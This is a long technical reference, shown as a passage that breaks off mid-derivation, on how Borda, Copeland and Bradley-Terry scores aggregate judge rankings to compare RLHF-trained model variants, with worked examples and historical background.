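# Borda, Copeland, Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce scores for comparing RLHF-trained models from ranked lists

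## Scoring trained models from ranked lists: the setting and two small examples

Borda counts, Copeland scores, the Bradley-Terry model and the Plackett-Luce model each turn a collection of rankings into one score per candidate. The first two come from the study of voting, and the last two are statistical models of how people choose between options. Researchers who train language models use all four to compare versions of a model. A judge ranks the versions' answers to each of many questions, and the rule combines those rankings into a single order. The four rules often produce the same order, but on some data they disagree, and the choice of rule then determines which version ranks first.

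### How preference training works

A language model starts out as a program that continues text, so when given a question it may answer or it may ramble like a web page. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements of answers to train the model to give answers they prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions, using example questions with good answers. Next, they show people two or more answers to the same question and ask them to pick the better one. They use these comparisons to fit a reward model, usually adapted from the language model, which takes a question and an answer and returns one number. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

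Fitting the reward model raises the score of each chosen answer relative to the rejected answer it was paired with. The fit depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't affect it. The score only approximates what people want, and training too hard to maximize it produces answers that score well without being better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model being trained moves further from its starting point.

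Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. For each pair, it measures how far training has shifted the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers from their values under a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss falls as the chosen answer's shift increases relative to the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer's log-probability drops by 1 and the rejected answer's by 3, the gap is 2 in favour of the chosen answer, so the loss falls even though both answers have become less likely. Lambert notes that this happens in practice and that its effect on the model's other behaviour is not well understood.

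### Several variants, one judge

Both routes can produce many different models, because developers have to choose whose comparisons to use, how much weight each person gets, which loss to minimise and how large the training steps should be. Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates on a new base model, then repeating the best few settings with different random seeds, because the seed alone can noticeably change the result. Other teams vary the raters, as Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) did in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They trained four versions of one model on different sets or weightings of raters and compared them with the untrained original. In this reference, a variant is any of the competing models, including the untrained one.

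Standard tests are of limited use for choosing among variants. Preference training mostly changes how a model answers, so scores on knowledge-heavy multiple-choice tests barely change, and most of the questions that matter here have no answer key. The team therefore asks a judge, either a person or another language model, which answers are better.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes three ways of putting that request to a language model. A pointwise judge grades one answer at a time, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge orders a whole set. Grades are useful only if a 4 on one question means the same as a 4 on another, which an ordering doesn't require. Listwise judging also takes fewer requests than pairwise judging, because five variants form ten pairs and a single request to rank their answers covers all ten. But a ranking doesn't show how much better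 one answer is than another.

The judge is now often a model because models are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, while a judgement from a model such as GPT-4o costs under a cent. How far to trust the model's judgement depends on the task. In a test on mathematical search results, *SABER-Math* (2026) reports that a pairwise model judge agreed with human annotators 78% of the time (95% interval 72% to 83%), and 86% of the time on widely separated pairs. In *MindTailor* (2026), which compared three model judges on emotional-support conversations, any two judges gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of items when ties counted as a verdict, and on 82% to 91% when neither called a tie. The paper cites agreement between humans of about 63% and 81% from a 2023 study of chat answers. These are all pairwise verdicts on other tasks, so they give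 only a rough idea of what to expect from a judge ordering five answers at once.

This kind of disagreement may matter less than it seems. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that a judge's inconsistencies occur mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake does little harm to the overall ranking. In a simulation and on two collections of human-rated texts, the usual consistency measures correlated only weakly with how accurately the judge ranked the texts. This is less reassuring for variants of one base model, because they are likely to be close in quality and the team wants to know their order.

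Judges can be consistently biased as well as noisy. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from models has low noise and high bias. Known biases include favoring longer answers, answers in a certain position in the prompt, and the judge's own writing. Asking the same judge again reduces noise but doesn't reduce its preference for longer answers. Shuffling the order of the answers helps only with position bias.

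### Two places where preferences are added up

A team that trains and compares variants in this way aggregates preferences twice, and it is easy to confuse the two.

During training, the candidates are possible answers to a question, the voters are the people who compared them, and the output is a reward for each answer. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that standard methods treat conflicting comparisons as noisy readings of one shared opinion. They argue that when people really disagree, fitting a single reward amounts to deciding whose view prevails, even if nobody thinks of it as a vote.

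During evaluation, the variants are the candidates, and each ranking from the judge is a ballot. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) proposes this approach for AI systems in general, with each task acting as a voter that ranks the systems and the evaluator choosing a voting rule for its known properties. Public leaderboards work in a similar way. On LMArena, users vote between two models' answers, and the site fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes (*Pluralistic Leaderboards*, 2026).

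Training and evaluation also use different data. Training comparisons cover a tiny fraction of all possible answers, and the reward model must generalize to answers nobody has compared. In an evaluation, every variant usually answers every question, so each ranking is complete, and the scores apply only to those variants, those questions and that judge. Most of this reference covers evaluation, but a section near the end covers the use of the same rules in reward training.

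### Lists, wins and positions

A ranked list is one judge's ordering of the variants' answers to one question, from best to worst. The lists are the raw data, and two tables summarise them.

The win matrix has a row and a column for every variant, and the entry N(x, y) is the number of lists that place x above y. Each list adds one win for each variant over every variant below it. For example, the list A, C, B adds one win for A over C, one for A over B and one for C over B. If there are n complete lists without ties, N(x, y) and N(y, x) add up to n, so the entries on one side of the diagonal determine those on the other. Some papers use the margin N(x, y) − N(y, x) instead. When a judge allows ties, a common fix is to credit each side with half a win, as *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) does.

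The table of positions, which the voting literature calls a position matrix, shows how many lists put each variant first, second, third and so on. Every row and column adds up to n, because each variant has exactly one place in every list and each place holds exactly one variant. *Properties of Position Matrices and Their Elections* (2023) describes this table and the table of pairwise counts as counterparts. Pairwise counts are enough for many rules built on majority contests, and position counts are enough for rules that award points by place.

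Both tables discard information. Five variants can appear in 120 orders, so a full record of the lists needs a count for each order. Once n is known, the win matrix contains only ten independent numbers, and the table of positions contains only sixteen. Many different collections of lists therefore produce the same table.

The table of positions also does not determine who beats whom. In the three lists (A, B, C), (B, C, A) and (C, A, B), each variant is first once, second once and third once. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2–1. Reversing all three lists leaves the table of positions unchanged but flips every one of those results. *Drawing a Map of Elections* (2025) gives another example of different elections with the same position matrix, and notes that even counting the elections that share a given matrix is computationally hard in general.

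### The duplicate example

Five lists rank three variants, A, B and C. Two lists read A, C, B and three read B, A, C.

| Variant | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Times first | Times second | Times third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | – | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | – | 0 | 2 | 3 |

B beats A by 3–2 and C by 3–2, and A beats C by 5–0. In every list, C sits directly below A. A team might see this if C were a near copy of A, perhaps the same training run with another random seed, whose answers are always slightly worse. Lanctot and colleagues observe that such near-duplicates arise naturally when developers test small variations on one system.

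With so few lists, the win matrix happens to determine all five. Every list places A above C, which leaves three possible orders: A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C. B is above A in three lists, and only B, A, C has B above A, so that order must occur three times. Those three lists include all of B's wins over C, so A, B, C cannot occur, and the other two lists must be A, C, B.

B comes first most often and beats both A and C head to head. A is never ranked below second and has more pairwise wins in total, but five of its seven wins are over C. Without C, the same judgements would put B ahead of A by three lists to two. The later sections examine whether including C changes how A and B rank against each other under each rule.

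### The split example

Twenty lists rank X, Y and Z. Eleven read X, Y, Z and nine read Z, Y, X.

| Variant | Wins over X | Wins over Y | Wins over Z | Times first | Times second | Times third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 11 | 11 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Y | 9 | – | 11 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Z | 9 | 9 | – | 9 | 0 | 11 |

X beats Y, Y beats Z and X beats Z, each by 11–9. The lists are close to what election researchers call antagonism, in which half the voters rank the candidates one way and half the opposite way, though here one side is slightly larger. *Map of Elections* (2024) describes antagonism as a clear conflict. The conflict here could reflect two groups of judges with opposed tastes, or a single judge who prefers X on one kind of question and Z on another. Once the team pools the lists, neither table distinguishes these cases.

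This time the lists cannot be recovered from the win matrix. Suppose instead that two lists read X, Y, Z, nine read Y, X, Z and nine read Z, X, Y. X is above Y in eleven lists, Y is above Z in eleven, and X is above Z in eleven, so the win matrix is the same as before. But X is now first in only two lists and second in the other eighteen, while Y and Z are each first in nine. In total, 55 different collections of twenty lists produce this matrix. Borda, Copeland and Bradley-Terry use only the win matrix when they run on complete lists, so they must give all 55 collections the same scores. Plackett-Luce uses the whole order of each list and can give some of these collections different scores.

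The question is again which variant is best, and there is a case for each of the three. X wins both its contests and comes first in most lists, but it comes last in nine of the twenty. Y never comes last, but it never comes first either. Z loses both its contests by two lists, yet comes first in nearly half of the lists. A team that can release only one model has to decide whether X's narrow majority matters more than Y never coming last, and the team's choice of scoring rule may decide this before anyone has discussed it.

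## Borda count: the average position in the lists

Borda count gives a variant points for its position in each list and averages the points over all the lists. With m variants, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place, so with five variants the points are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A variant with average position p therefore has an average Borda score of m − p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* uses the same points but adds them up. Averaging makes the score independent of how many lists the judge produced. Some authors give last place 1 point instead of 0, which raises every average by 1 without changing the order.

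### Points are pairwise wins

The variant in position k of a list earns m − k points, and exactly m − k rivals stand below it, so its points equal its pairwise wins in that list. Over n lists it takes part in n(m − 1) comparisons, and therefore

average Borda score ÷ (m − 1) = average win rate.

Sana and colleagues report average Borda scores and win rates for their five models in separate columns. The top model has 2.459 and 0.615, and the untrained one has 1.488 and 0.372. Dividing each Borda score by 4 gives the win rate. The columns therefore contain the same measurement in different units, and their agreement is not extra evidence for the ranking. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Arrow* that public benchmarks such as MTEB are increasingly using Borda, and that it ranks models exactly as the already widely used mean win rate does.

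The points in every list of m variants add up to m(m − 1)/2. The average score is therefore (m − 1)/2, which is a win rate of one half, and one variant can gain only what others lose. A high score means that a variant did well against the others in the lists, but all of them may still be poor.

Jean-Charles de Borda, a French mathematician and naval engineer, described both ways of counting in his *Mémoire sur les Élections au Scrutin*. The French Academy of Sciences printed it in 1784, in its volume for 1781, with a note that he had brought the idea to the Academy in 1770. Voters rank the candidates in one kind of election, and candidates meet in pairs in the other. Borda stated that the two give the same result, but he proved it only for three candidates. He preferred rankings because the number of paired elections grows quickly. Nicholas of Cusa had proposed a similar points system in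 1433 for choosing the Holy Roman Emperor. The Academy used Borda's method to elect members from 1795, but voters learned to manipulate it by ranking strong rivals low. According to Barnett, in *The French Connection*, mathematicians then largely forgot the work until the twentieth century.

### Both examples scored

| Variant | Points from places | Total | Average per list | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
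| A | 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 | 7 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 3 × 2 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 × 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| X | 11 × 2 | 22 | 1.1 | 0.55 |
| Y | 20 × 1 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Z | 9 × 2 | 18 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

In the duplicate example, A has the highest Borda count, although B beats it 3–2. B gains one point on A in that contest, but A gains two on B by beating C more often than B does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a larger example of the same kind, with 21 voters and four candidates. One candidate beats each of the others by majority but finishes second on Borda points, 38 to 44. The Borda winner loses to this majority favourite 10–11, and both beat a third candidate 13–8. Against the fourth, the Borda winner wins 21–0 and the majority favourite 14–7, a seven-vote difference that outweighs the one-vote loss. Borda and his contemporary Condorcet disagreed over which of these candidates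 should win, and the question is still disputed. Among later writers, Donald Saari and Michael Dummett side with Borda, and Mathias Risse and Steven Brams with Condorcet.

Borda thus uses the size of each victory, which the Copeland score leaves out because it counts only majority wins. But Borda adds the victories together, so the total doesn't show which opponents a variant beat. A's total would still be 7 if it had won those points evenly against B and C.

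The total also doesn't show how much a variant's position changes from list to list. X gets 22 points from eleven first places and nine last places. It also gets 22 points in the alternative set of lists from the previous section, where it is first twice and second eighteen times. The standard deviation of X's points per list is about 1.0 in the first case and 0.3 in the second. Reporting the standard deviation or the full table of positions next to the average shows this difference.

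### Every step counts the same

Borda gives every step between adjacent positions the same weight. Suppose a judge finds the first two of five answers almost equally good, the fourth passable and the fifth dangerous. Swapping the first two moves one point from one variant to the other, and so does swapping the last two.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show how this can go wrong with an example of three questions and three ways of answering. A is best on the first two questions and worst on the third, B is second on all three, and C is worst on the first two and best on the third. The Borda totals are 4 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. If, for illustration, A's answers are worth 1, 1 and 0, B's 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, and C's 0, 0 and 1, then B has the highest total value, 2.6 against 2 for A and 1 for C. Borda still puts B second, because two narrow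 defeats lower its score as much as two heavy ones would.

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, nevertheless gives an argument for inferring how strongly a voter prefers x to y from where the voter places a third candidate, z. Suppose the voter assigns the three candidates any three values, high, middle and low. If z lies between x and y, the gap between x and y is from high to low. If z lies below both, the gap is only from high to middle. An observer with no reason to tell the candidates apart must treat each assignment of the values as equally likely, so the expected gap is larger when z lies in between.

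This shows that two steps are worth more than one on average, but not that they are worth twice as much, which depends on how quality is distributed. If the variants' qualities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, the expected gaps between neighbouring places are all equal, and Borda's equally spaced points match them. If five qualities are drawn independently from a normal distribution, the expected gaps at the two ends are about a third larger than those in the middle, so Borda gives the end steps too little weight.

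Maskin derives the equal steps differently. Kenneth Arrow's independence condition requires the final order of x and y to depend only on how each voter orders those two. Maskin relaxes it so that the number of candidates a voter places between x and y may also matter. He then adds milder conditions, such as treating all voters alike and all candidates alike, and proves that Borda is the only rule that meets them all. Together, the conditions imply that a voter who places x two positions above y exactly cancels two voters who place y one position above x, although none of the conditions explicitly involves comparisons between voters.

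Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite numbers by adding a condition that small changes in the voters' preferences should not affect the outcome too much. The result also depends on Maskin's milder conditions. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three candidates that satisfy the relaxed independence condition and other sensible requirements but are far from Borda. Maskin cites a rule of Gendler's that fails only one of Maskin's conditions. That condition requires that if separate groups of voters all arrive at the same complete order, its top candidate must also win when the groups are pooled. This is a natural requirement for an evaluation, because if coding questions and writing questions yield the same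 order of variants, few teams would accept a different winner from the two sets combined.

The argument from distance is weakest in cases like the duplicate example. One of Maskin's illustrations has the same pattern: 45% of voters rank the options x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. He defends Borda's choice of x by arguing that the first group may care more. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same five lists as the duplicate example, with colours in place of variants, and call the same result counterintuitive because a majority put another colour first.

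Which reading is right depends on what C is. If C is an unrelated variant, its place between A and B in two lists is some evidence that the judge saw a wide gap between them. If C is a near copy of A, it always ranks next to A, and its position is no evidence of how far A is from B. Borda puts A ahead in both cases. Maskin's observer cannot tell the candidates apart, but a team that trained C from A's recipe can.

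### Compromise or blandness

Defenders of the Borda count value it for finding compromises. Halpern and colleagues describe a Borda score as the probability of beating a randomly drawn rival, so an answer gains more from being acceptable against many alternatives than from having devoted supporters. An answer that no group strongly objects to can finish ahead of one that a narrow majority prefers.

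The split example doesn't behave this way. Y is second in every list, but with three variants second place earns exactly the average score, so X or Z must finish ahead of Y unless all three tie. With more variants, second place earns more than the average. Suppose eleven lists read X, Y, Z, W and nine read Z, Y, W, X. Y wins with 40 points although it is never first, followed by Z with 38, X with 33 and W with 9. X finishes third even though it is first in a majority of the lists and beats each rival 11–9.

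Halpern and colleagues report the criticism that Borda can rank an unremarkable response with broad, moderate approval above a distinctive one that people either love or hate. Y may be a model that answers every question competently, or one that hedges every answer and so never offends. Both would produce the same lists and receive the same points.

The reason X came last in nine lists matters more here than the points. If its answers in those lists were harmful or badly wrong, Y's consistency is a good reason to release Y. If the judge merely liked them less, a team that releases Y gives up the model ranked first in most lists to avoid a small loss. Reading a sample of the bottom-ranked answers would settle this better than any change to the points.

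The case for compromise also comes from elections, where people have to live under the winner even if they ranked that candidate last. It applies to models when the lists come from people with opposed views. When one judge ranks answers to many questions, nine last places may mean only that X is weak on certain topics. The average is then more like an exam mark across subjects, and it may make sense to improve X on its weak topics or report them separately.

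### Ties and missing variants

When a judge declares a tie, the tied variants should split the points for the places they occupy equally. If two of five variants tie for second, they share the 3 and 2 points for second and third place and get 2.5 each. This matches the half-win convention for the win matrix, where each gets two wins over the rivals below it and half a win over the other. Giving both variants 3 points, or both 2, changes the total number of points in the list, and the scores no longer correspond to win rates.

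If the judge names only the best three of five, the team can treat the other two as tied for last, with half a point each, because both are known to rank below the three. A variant whose answer the judge never saw needs different handling, because giving it 0 points would record four defeats in comparisons that did not take place. If the variant failed to produce an answer, the team may reasonably count that as last place, provided it sets the rule before looking at the results.

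Average points from lists of different lengths are not comparable. A variant that is second in every five-way list averages 3 points, while one that is first in every three-way list averages only 2. Dividing each list's points by the number of rivals in it gives 0.75 and 1.0, which puts both on the scale of win rates. This doesn't correct for the strength of the rivals, though. If the variant that always came first was compared with only the two weakest models, its perfect record is weak evidence of quality. A Bradley-Terry fit addresses this by estimating the rivals' strengths jointly with the variant's own. Gordienko and colleagues point to a Borda-based method by Himmi and colleagues (2024) for benchmarks with missing scores.

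The simplest way to handle missing variants is to keep only the lists that contain every variant. This is safe when variants are missing by chance. But if one variant tends to time out on hard questions, discarding the incomplete lists removes the questions on which it does worst and raises its score.

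## Copeland score: the number of majority wins

A variant's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats by majority, plus half a point for each exact tie. The score uses the win matrix to compare each pair of variants, where x beats y if more lists rank x above y than y above x. With m variants, the score runs from 0 to m − 1.

Some authors also subtract the number of rivals that beat the variant. Their score equals 2C − (m − 1), where C is the score defined above, so it ranks the variants in the same order but ranges from −(m − 1) to m − 1.

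The Copeland score is named after the mathematician Arthur Copeland, who proposed the rule in a 1951 lecture. Ramon Llull, a Catalan mystic, had described almost the same system in the thirteenth century for choosing abbots, bishops and perhaps the pope. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2008), in *Llull and Copeland Voting Computationally Resist Bribery and Control*, point out that the two systems differ only in how they score a tie. Llull gave both sides a full point, while most modern authors give each side half a point and a few give nothing.

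The number of points given for a tie can change which model wins. Suppose model D beats E, E beats F, and D ties with F. If a tie earns half a point, D wins with 1.5 to E's 1. If a tie earns nothing, D and E both score 1, although D beat E and lost to neither model. Exact ties are rare with thousands of lists but common with a small, even number of lists.

### Why a Condorcet winner always ranks first

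A Condorcet winner is a variant that beats every other variant by majority. Condorcet believed that such a candidate should win the election. There may be none, and there can be at most one, because two would each have to beat the other.

If there is a Condorcet winner, it has the highest Copeland score. It beats all m − 1 rivals, so it scores m − 1. Every other variant loses to it and can score at most m − 2.

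| Variant | Beats by majority | Loses to | Copeland score | Average Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (5–0) | B (2–3) | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | A (3–2), C (3–2) | – | 2 | 1.2 |
| C | – | A (0–5), B (2–3) | 0 | 0.4 |
| X | Y (11–9), Z (11–9) | – | 2 | 1.1 |
| Y | Z (11–9) | X (9–11) | 1 | 1.0 |
| Z | – | X (9–11), Y (9–11) | 0 | 0.9 |

B is the Condorcet winner in the duplicate example, and X is in the split example. A's 5–0 win over C puts it first under Borda but earns only one Copeland point, the same as B's 3–2 win over C. Maura-Rivero and colleagues want language-model training methods to be Condorcet-consistent, meaning that they always choose the Condorcet winner when there is one. Copeland has this property, but Borda doesn't.

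### What the majority step discards

A variant gets one point for beating a rival, whether it does so in 51% or 99% of the lists. In the split example, the scores would still be 2, 1 and 0 if all twenty lists ranked the variants X, Y, Z. Whenever the majorities form a consistent order without ties, the scores are m − 1, m − 2 and so on down to 0, which shows the order of the variants but not how close they are. *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input* (2025) gives the corresponding sequence for the version of the score that subtracts losses.

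Close pairs also make the score unstable. Suppose two of the eleven lists that read X, Y, Z had read Y, X, Z instead. Y would beat X by 11–9, so X's Copeland score would fall from 2 to 1 and Y's would rise from 1 to 2. Borda would swap them too, but each average would move by only 0.1, and the reader could see from the small gap that the two are nearly level. Collecting more lists helps slowly, because it takes about 10,000 independent lists to put a 51% majority two standard errors above 50%.

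The advantage of discarding margins is that a very weak variant can add at most one point to any rival's score. It is less clear how much accuracy is lost. In *Joint Consistency*, Yao, Gastpar and colleagues (2026) used several rules to pick the right answer to competition mathematics problems from a pool of candidates, applying each rule to the same pairwise judgements from a language model. Averaged over the twelve settings of their main comparison, Copeland was right 85.0% of the time and a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses the margins, 86.2%. Bradley-Terry led by about five points on one of the four competitions. On the other three, the two were never more than 2.3 points apart, and Copeland was ahead more often than not.

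The choice of rule may matter little with enough data. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) ranked 20 models on four mathematics benchmarks with 72 methods, including several voting rules. Using all 80 attempts at each question, most methods gave nearly the same order as average accuracy. The largest deviations came from a few voting rules and from methods that weight questions by difficulty. But both studies used problems with known answers, unlike most comparisons of preference-trained variants.

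### Ties and cycles

With five variants and no exactly tied pairs, only nine sets of Copeland scores are possible, from 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 to 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, and in eight of them at least two variants share a score. If a coin flip decided each of the ten pairs, this would happen 88% of the time, so shared scores are common when variants are nearly equal in quality.

If no pair is tied and two variants have the same score, the majorities form a cycle. Suppose x beats y and both have a score of k. Then x beats k − 1 variants other than y, while y beats k variants other than x. So y beats some variant z that x does not beat. Since there are no ties, z beats x, and the three variants form a cycle.

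For example, suppose that eleven lists rank the variants P, Q and R. Five have the order P > Q > R, three have Q > R > P, and three have R > P > Q. P beats Q by 8–3, Q beats R by 8–3, and R beats P by 6–5. Each variant beats one rival, so all three have a Copeland score of 1.

This tie means that no order of the three variants agrees with every majority. The Borda totals of 13, 11 and 9 don't show this, and neither would one fitted strength per variant, because strengths always form an order. A Bradley-Terry fit, which the next section explains, would put P first and predict that it beats R in about 62% of lists, but P is above R in five of the eleven, or 45%.

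The next step is to read the lists behind the tie. If the three orders come from different kinds of question, a separate ranking for each kind describes the variants better than a combined one. The cycle may also be noise, since P would be the Condorcet winner if just one list had placed P above R instead of below it. A team that still needs one winner can break the Copeland tie by Borda count, as Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin proposed. Borda count selects P here.

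Copeland scores also reveal how many cycles there are, by a formula that Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use to check model judges. Any three variants either form a cycle or include exactly one that beats the other two. A variant with score s beats both others in s(s − 1)/2 such trios. If no pair is tied, then

number of three-way cycles = m(m − 1)(m − 2)/6 − the sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all variants.

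Five variants form ten trios. Scores of 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 give 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 1 cycle. Five scores of 2 give 5 cycles, the maximum for five variants.

The cause of a cycle depends partly on whether the judge compared pairs or ranked whole lists. A judge that compares pairs can contradict itself, and Pokharel and colleagues review research finding that language models often do, especially when items are close in quality. A judge that ranks whole lists cannot contradict itself within a list, but majorities over many lists can still form a cycle, as they do for P, Q and R.

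A judge can be unreliable even if its comparisons contain no cycles. A judge that ordered the answers at random would produce no cycles within a list, but its next list would be different. Pokharel and colleagues had three models prioritise people for housing support and emergency care. Llama's comparisons contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most stable from run to run.

### Net wins are a different score

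Some papers use the name Copeland for net wins, which are a variant's pairwise wins minus its losses over all the lists, without the majority step. The column that Sana and colleagues label "Copeland" must contain net wins, because its values run into the thousands and a variant among five cannot score above 4 on either version of the Copeland score. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) describes Copeland as ranking models by "net win count", which could mean either net wins or the majority-based score.

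On complete lists, net wins contain the same information as the Borda count. Let b be a variant's average Borda score over n lists of m variants. Since Borda points are pairwise wins, it has nb wins, and the rest of its n(m − 1) comparisons are losses. Therefore

net wins = nb − [n(m − 1) − nb] = n[2b − (m − 1)].

Since n and m are the same for every variant, net wins always rank the variants in Borda order, with gaps proportional to the Borda gaps. In the duplicate example, the formula gives net wins of 5 × (2.8 − 2) = 4 for A, 2 for B and −6 for C, so A ranks first even though B has the highest Copeland score.

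Borda and Copeland scores agree when each pair has only one verdict, because that verdict is also the majority. They can differ only when a pair has several verdicts, since the margins can then vary. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) scores candidate translations from one verdict per pair, adding 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and traces the method to Llull. Its judge sees each pair in both orders to reduce position bias.

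Because the name "Copeland" is also used for a different score, a theorem about it may not apply to majority wins. In *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah and Wainwright (2015) analyse a "Copeland counting algorithm" that ranks items by their total number of pairwise wins, which they describe as a special case of Borda. They prove that it finds the k best items, meaning those most likely to beat a randomly chosen item, with high probability once the gap between the kth item and the next is large enough, and that no method can do so when the gap is smaller by more than a constant factor. This guarantee supports the Borda count but does not extend to the Copeland score. As comparisons accumulated in the same proportions as in the duplicate example, their algorithm would settle on A, while majority wins would settle on B.

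### Which lists form the majority

When a judge ranks the answers to each question several times, there are two ways to take a majority. One is to pool all the lists. The other is to find the majority winner of each pair on every question, then see which variant wins more questions. The results can differ, as with these two variants, S and T, on three questions with five lists each:

| Question | S above T | T above S | Majority |
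|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | S |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | S |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | T |
| All lists | 6 | 9 | T |

T beats S 9–6 in the pooled lists, but S wins two of the three questions. Pooling therefore gives T a Copeland score of 1 and S a score of 0, while counting each question's majority as one vote reverses the scores.

Whether it is better to take a majority per question or pool all the lists depends on where the repeated lists come from. If one judge ranks the same answers five times, the lists are repeated readings of a single opinion, and a majority per question removes some of the noise. If the lists come from five people, the difference between 5–0 and 3–2 reflects how many of them disagree, and pooling preserves it. Pooling also gives more weight to questions with more lists.

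Taking a majority per question tends to make a steady lead look larger. If a judge prefers S in 60% of independent readings on every question, then with five readings per question, S will win about 68% of the questions. A report that gives the share of questions S won should therefore also give the share of lists that rank S higher.

Studies count wins both per ranking and per question. Sana and colleagues, who have five rankings for each of 3,000 questions, compute win rates over all the rankings as well as a majority winner for each question. Hariri and colleagues pool wins over questions and attempts, so a model that solves a question in all 80 attempts gains 80 wins over a rival that always fails it. If they took a majority per question, the model would gain one win.

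A team might instead calculate Copeland scores on each question separately and average them. A variant's score then depends on how many questions it wins against each rival, as in a Borda count that uses each question's majority verdicts in place of a ranked list. The size of a win matters again, because a variant that beats a weak rival on every question gains more than one that beats it on just over half of them.

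## Bradley-Terry: a strength fitted to pairwise wins

The Bradley-Terry model gives each variant a numerical strength, and the probability that one variant beats another depends on the gap between their strengths. Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the observed wins most probable. On complete lists, this produces the same order as the Borda count. The orders can differ when some variants have faced stronger opponents than others, as happens on public leaderboards, because Bradley-Terry accounts for the strength of each opponent.

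### The model

Write s(x) for the strength of variant x. The probability that x beats y is the logistic function of the gap between them:

P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(x) − s(y))).

A strength gap of 0 gives x a 50% chance of beating y, a gap of 0.5 gives 62%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The odds that x beats y are e raised to the gap, so odds multiply along a chain. If x is a 2-to-1 favourite over y, and y is a 3-to-1 favourite over z, x must be a 6-to-1 favourite over z. Leaderboards often convert strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a gap of 1 becomes about 174 points.

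The win probabilities depend only on the differences between strengths, so adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change them. Two common ways to fix the constant are to make the strengths sum to zero and to set one item's strength to zero (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). If a team sets the untrained model's strength to zero, every other strength measures how far training moved a variant above or below it.

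Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician, introduced the model in 1929 to rate players in chess tournaments and called the ratings *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry developed it independently in 1952.

### Fitting the strengths

With N(x, y) again the number of lists that place x above y, the log-likelihood of the win matrix is the sum, over all ordered pairs, of

N(x, y) × log P(x beats y).

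Fitting the model means finding the strengths that maximise this sum. Its negative is the usual loss for training reward models. The sum treats all comparisons as independent, although pairs taken from the same list are not.

To see what the maximum looks like, raise s(x) by a tiny amount. The log-probability of each win over y rises in proportion to 1 − P, and the log-probability of each loss to y falls in proportion to P, where P is the probability that x beats y. If x and y met n(x, y) times, the net effect of that pair is

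N(x, y) × (1 − P) − N(y, x) × P = N(x, y) − n(x, y) × P.

At the maximum, these effects add up to zero over all of x's rivals. Therefore

x's observed wins = the sum over rivals y of n(x, y) × P(x beats y).

The right-hand side is x's expected number of wins under the model. The fitted model therefore reproduces every variant's total wins exactly, but it may be wrong about a variant's record against another specific variant.

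With three or more variants there is generally no formula for the strengths, but Zermelo gave a simple iteration. Let w(x) be e raised to s(x), and start with every w equal to 1. In each round, replace w(x) by

x's wins ÷ the sum over rivals y of n(x, y) / (w(x) + w(y)).

In the duplicate example, A has 7 wins, B has 6 and C has 2, and each pair met five times. The first round gives weights of 7 ÷ (5/2 + 5/2) = 1.4 for A, 1.2 for B and 0.4 for C, which are their average Borda scores. Taking logarithms and centring them on zero gives strengths of 0.47, 0.31 and −0.78. After a second round the strengths are 0.57, 0.34 and −0.91, and they settle at about 0.62, 0.31 and −0.93. The iteration can be slow on large data sets, where faster methods reach the same answer, but speed doesn't matter with five variants.

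### Why the order matches Borda

Suppose the judge has compared every pair n times, as n complete lists do. Divide the condition for x by n, and add ½ to both sides for the chance that x would beat an exact copy of itself. This gives

x's wins ÷ n + ½ = f(s(x)),

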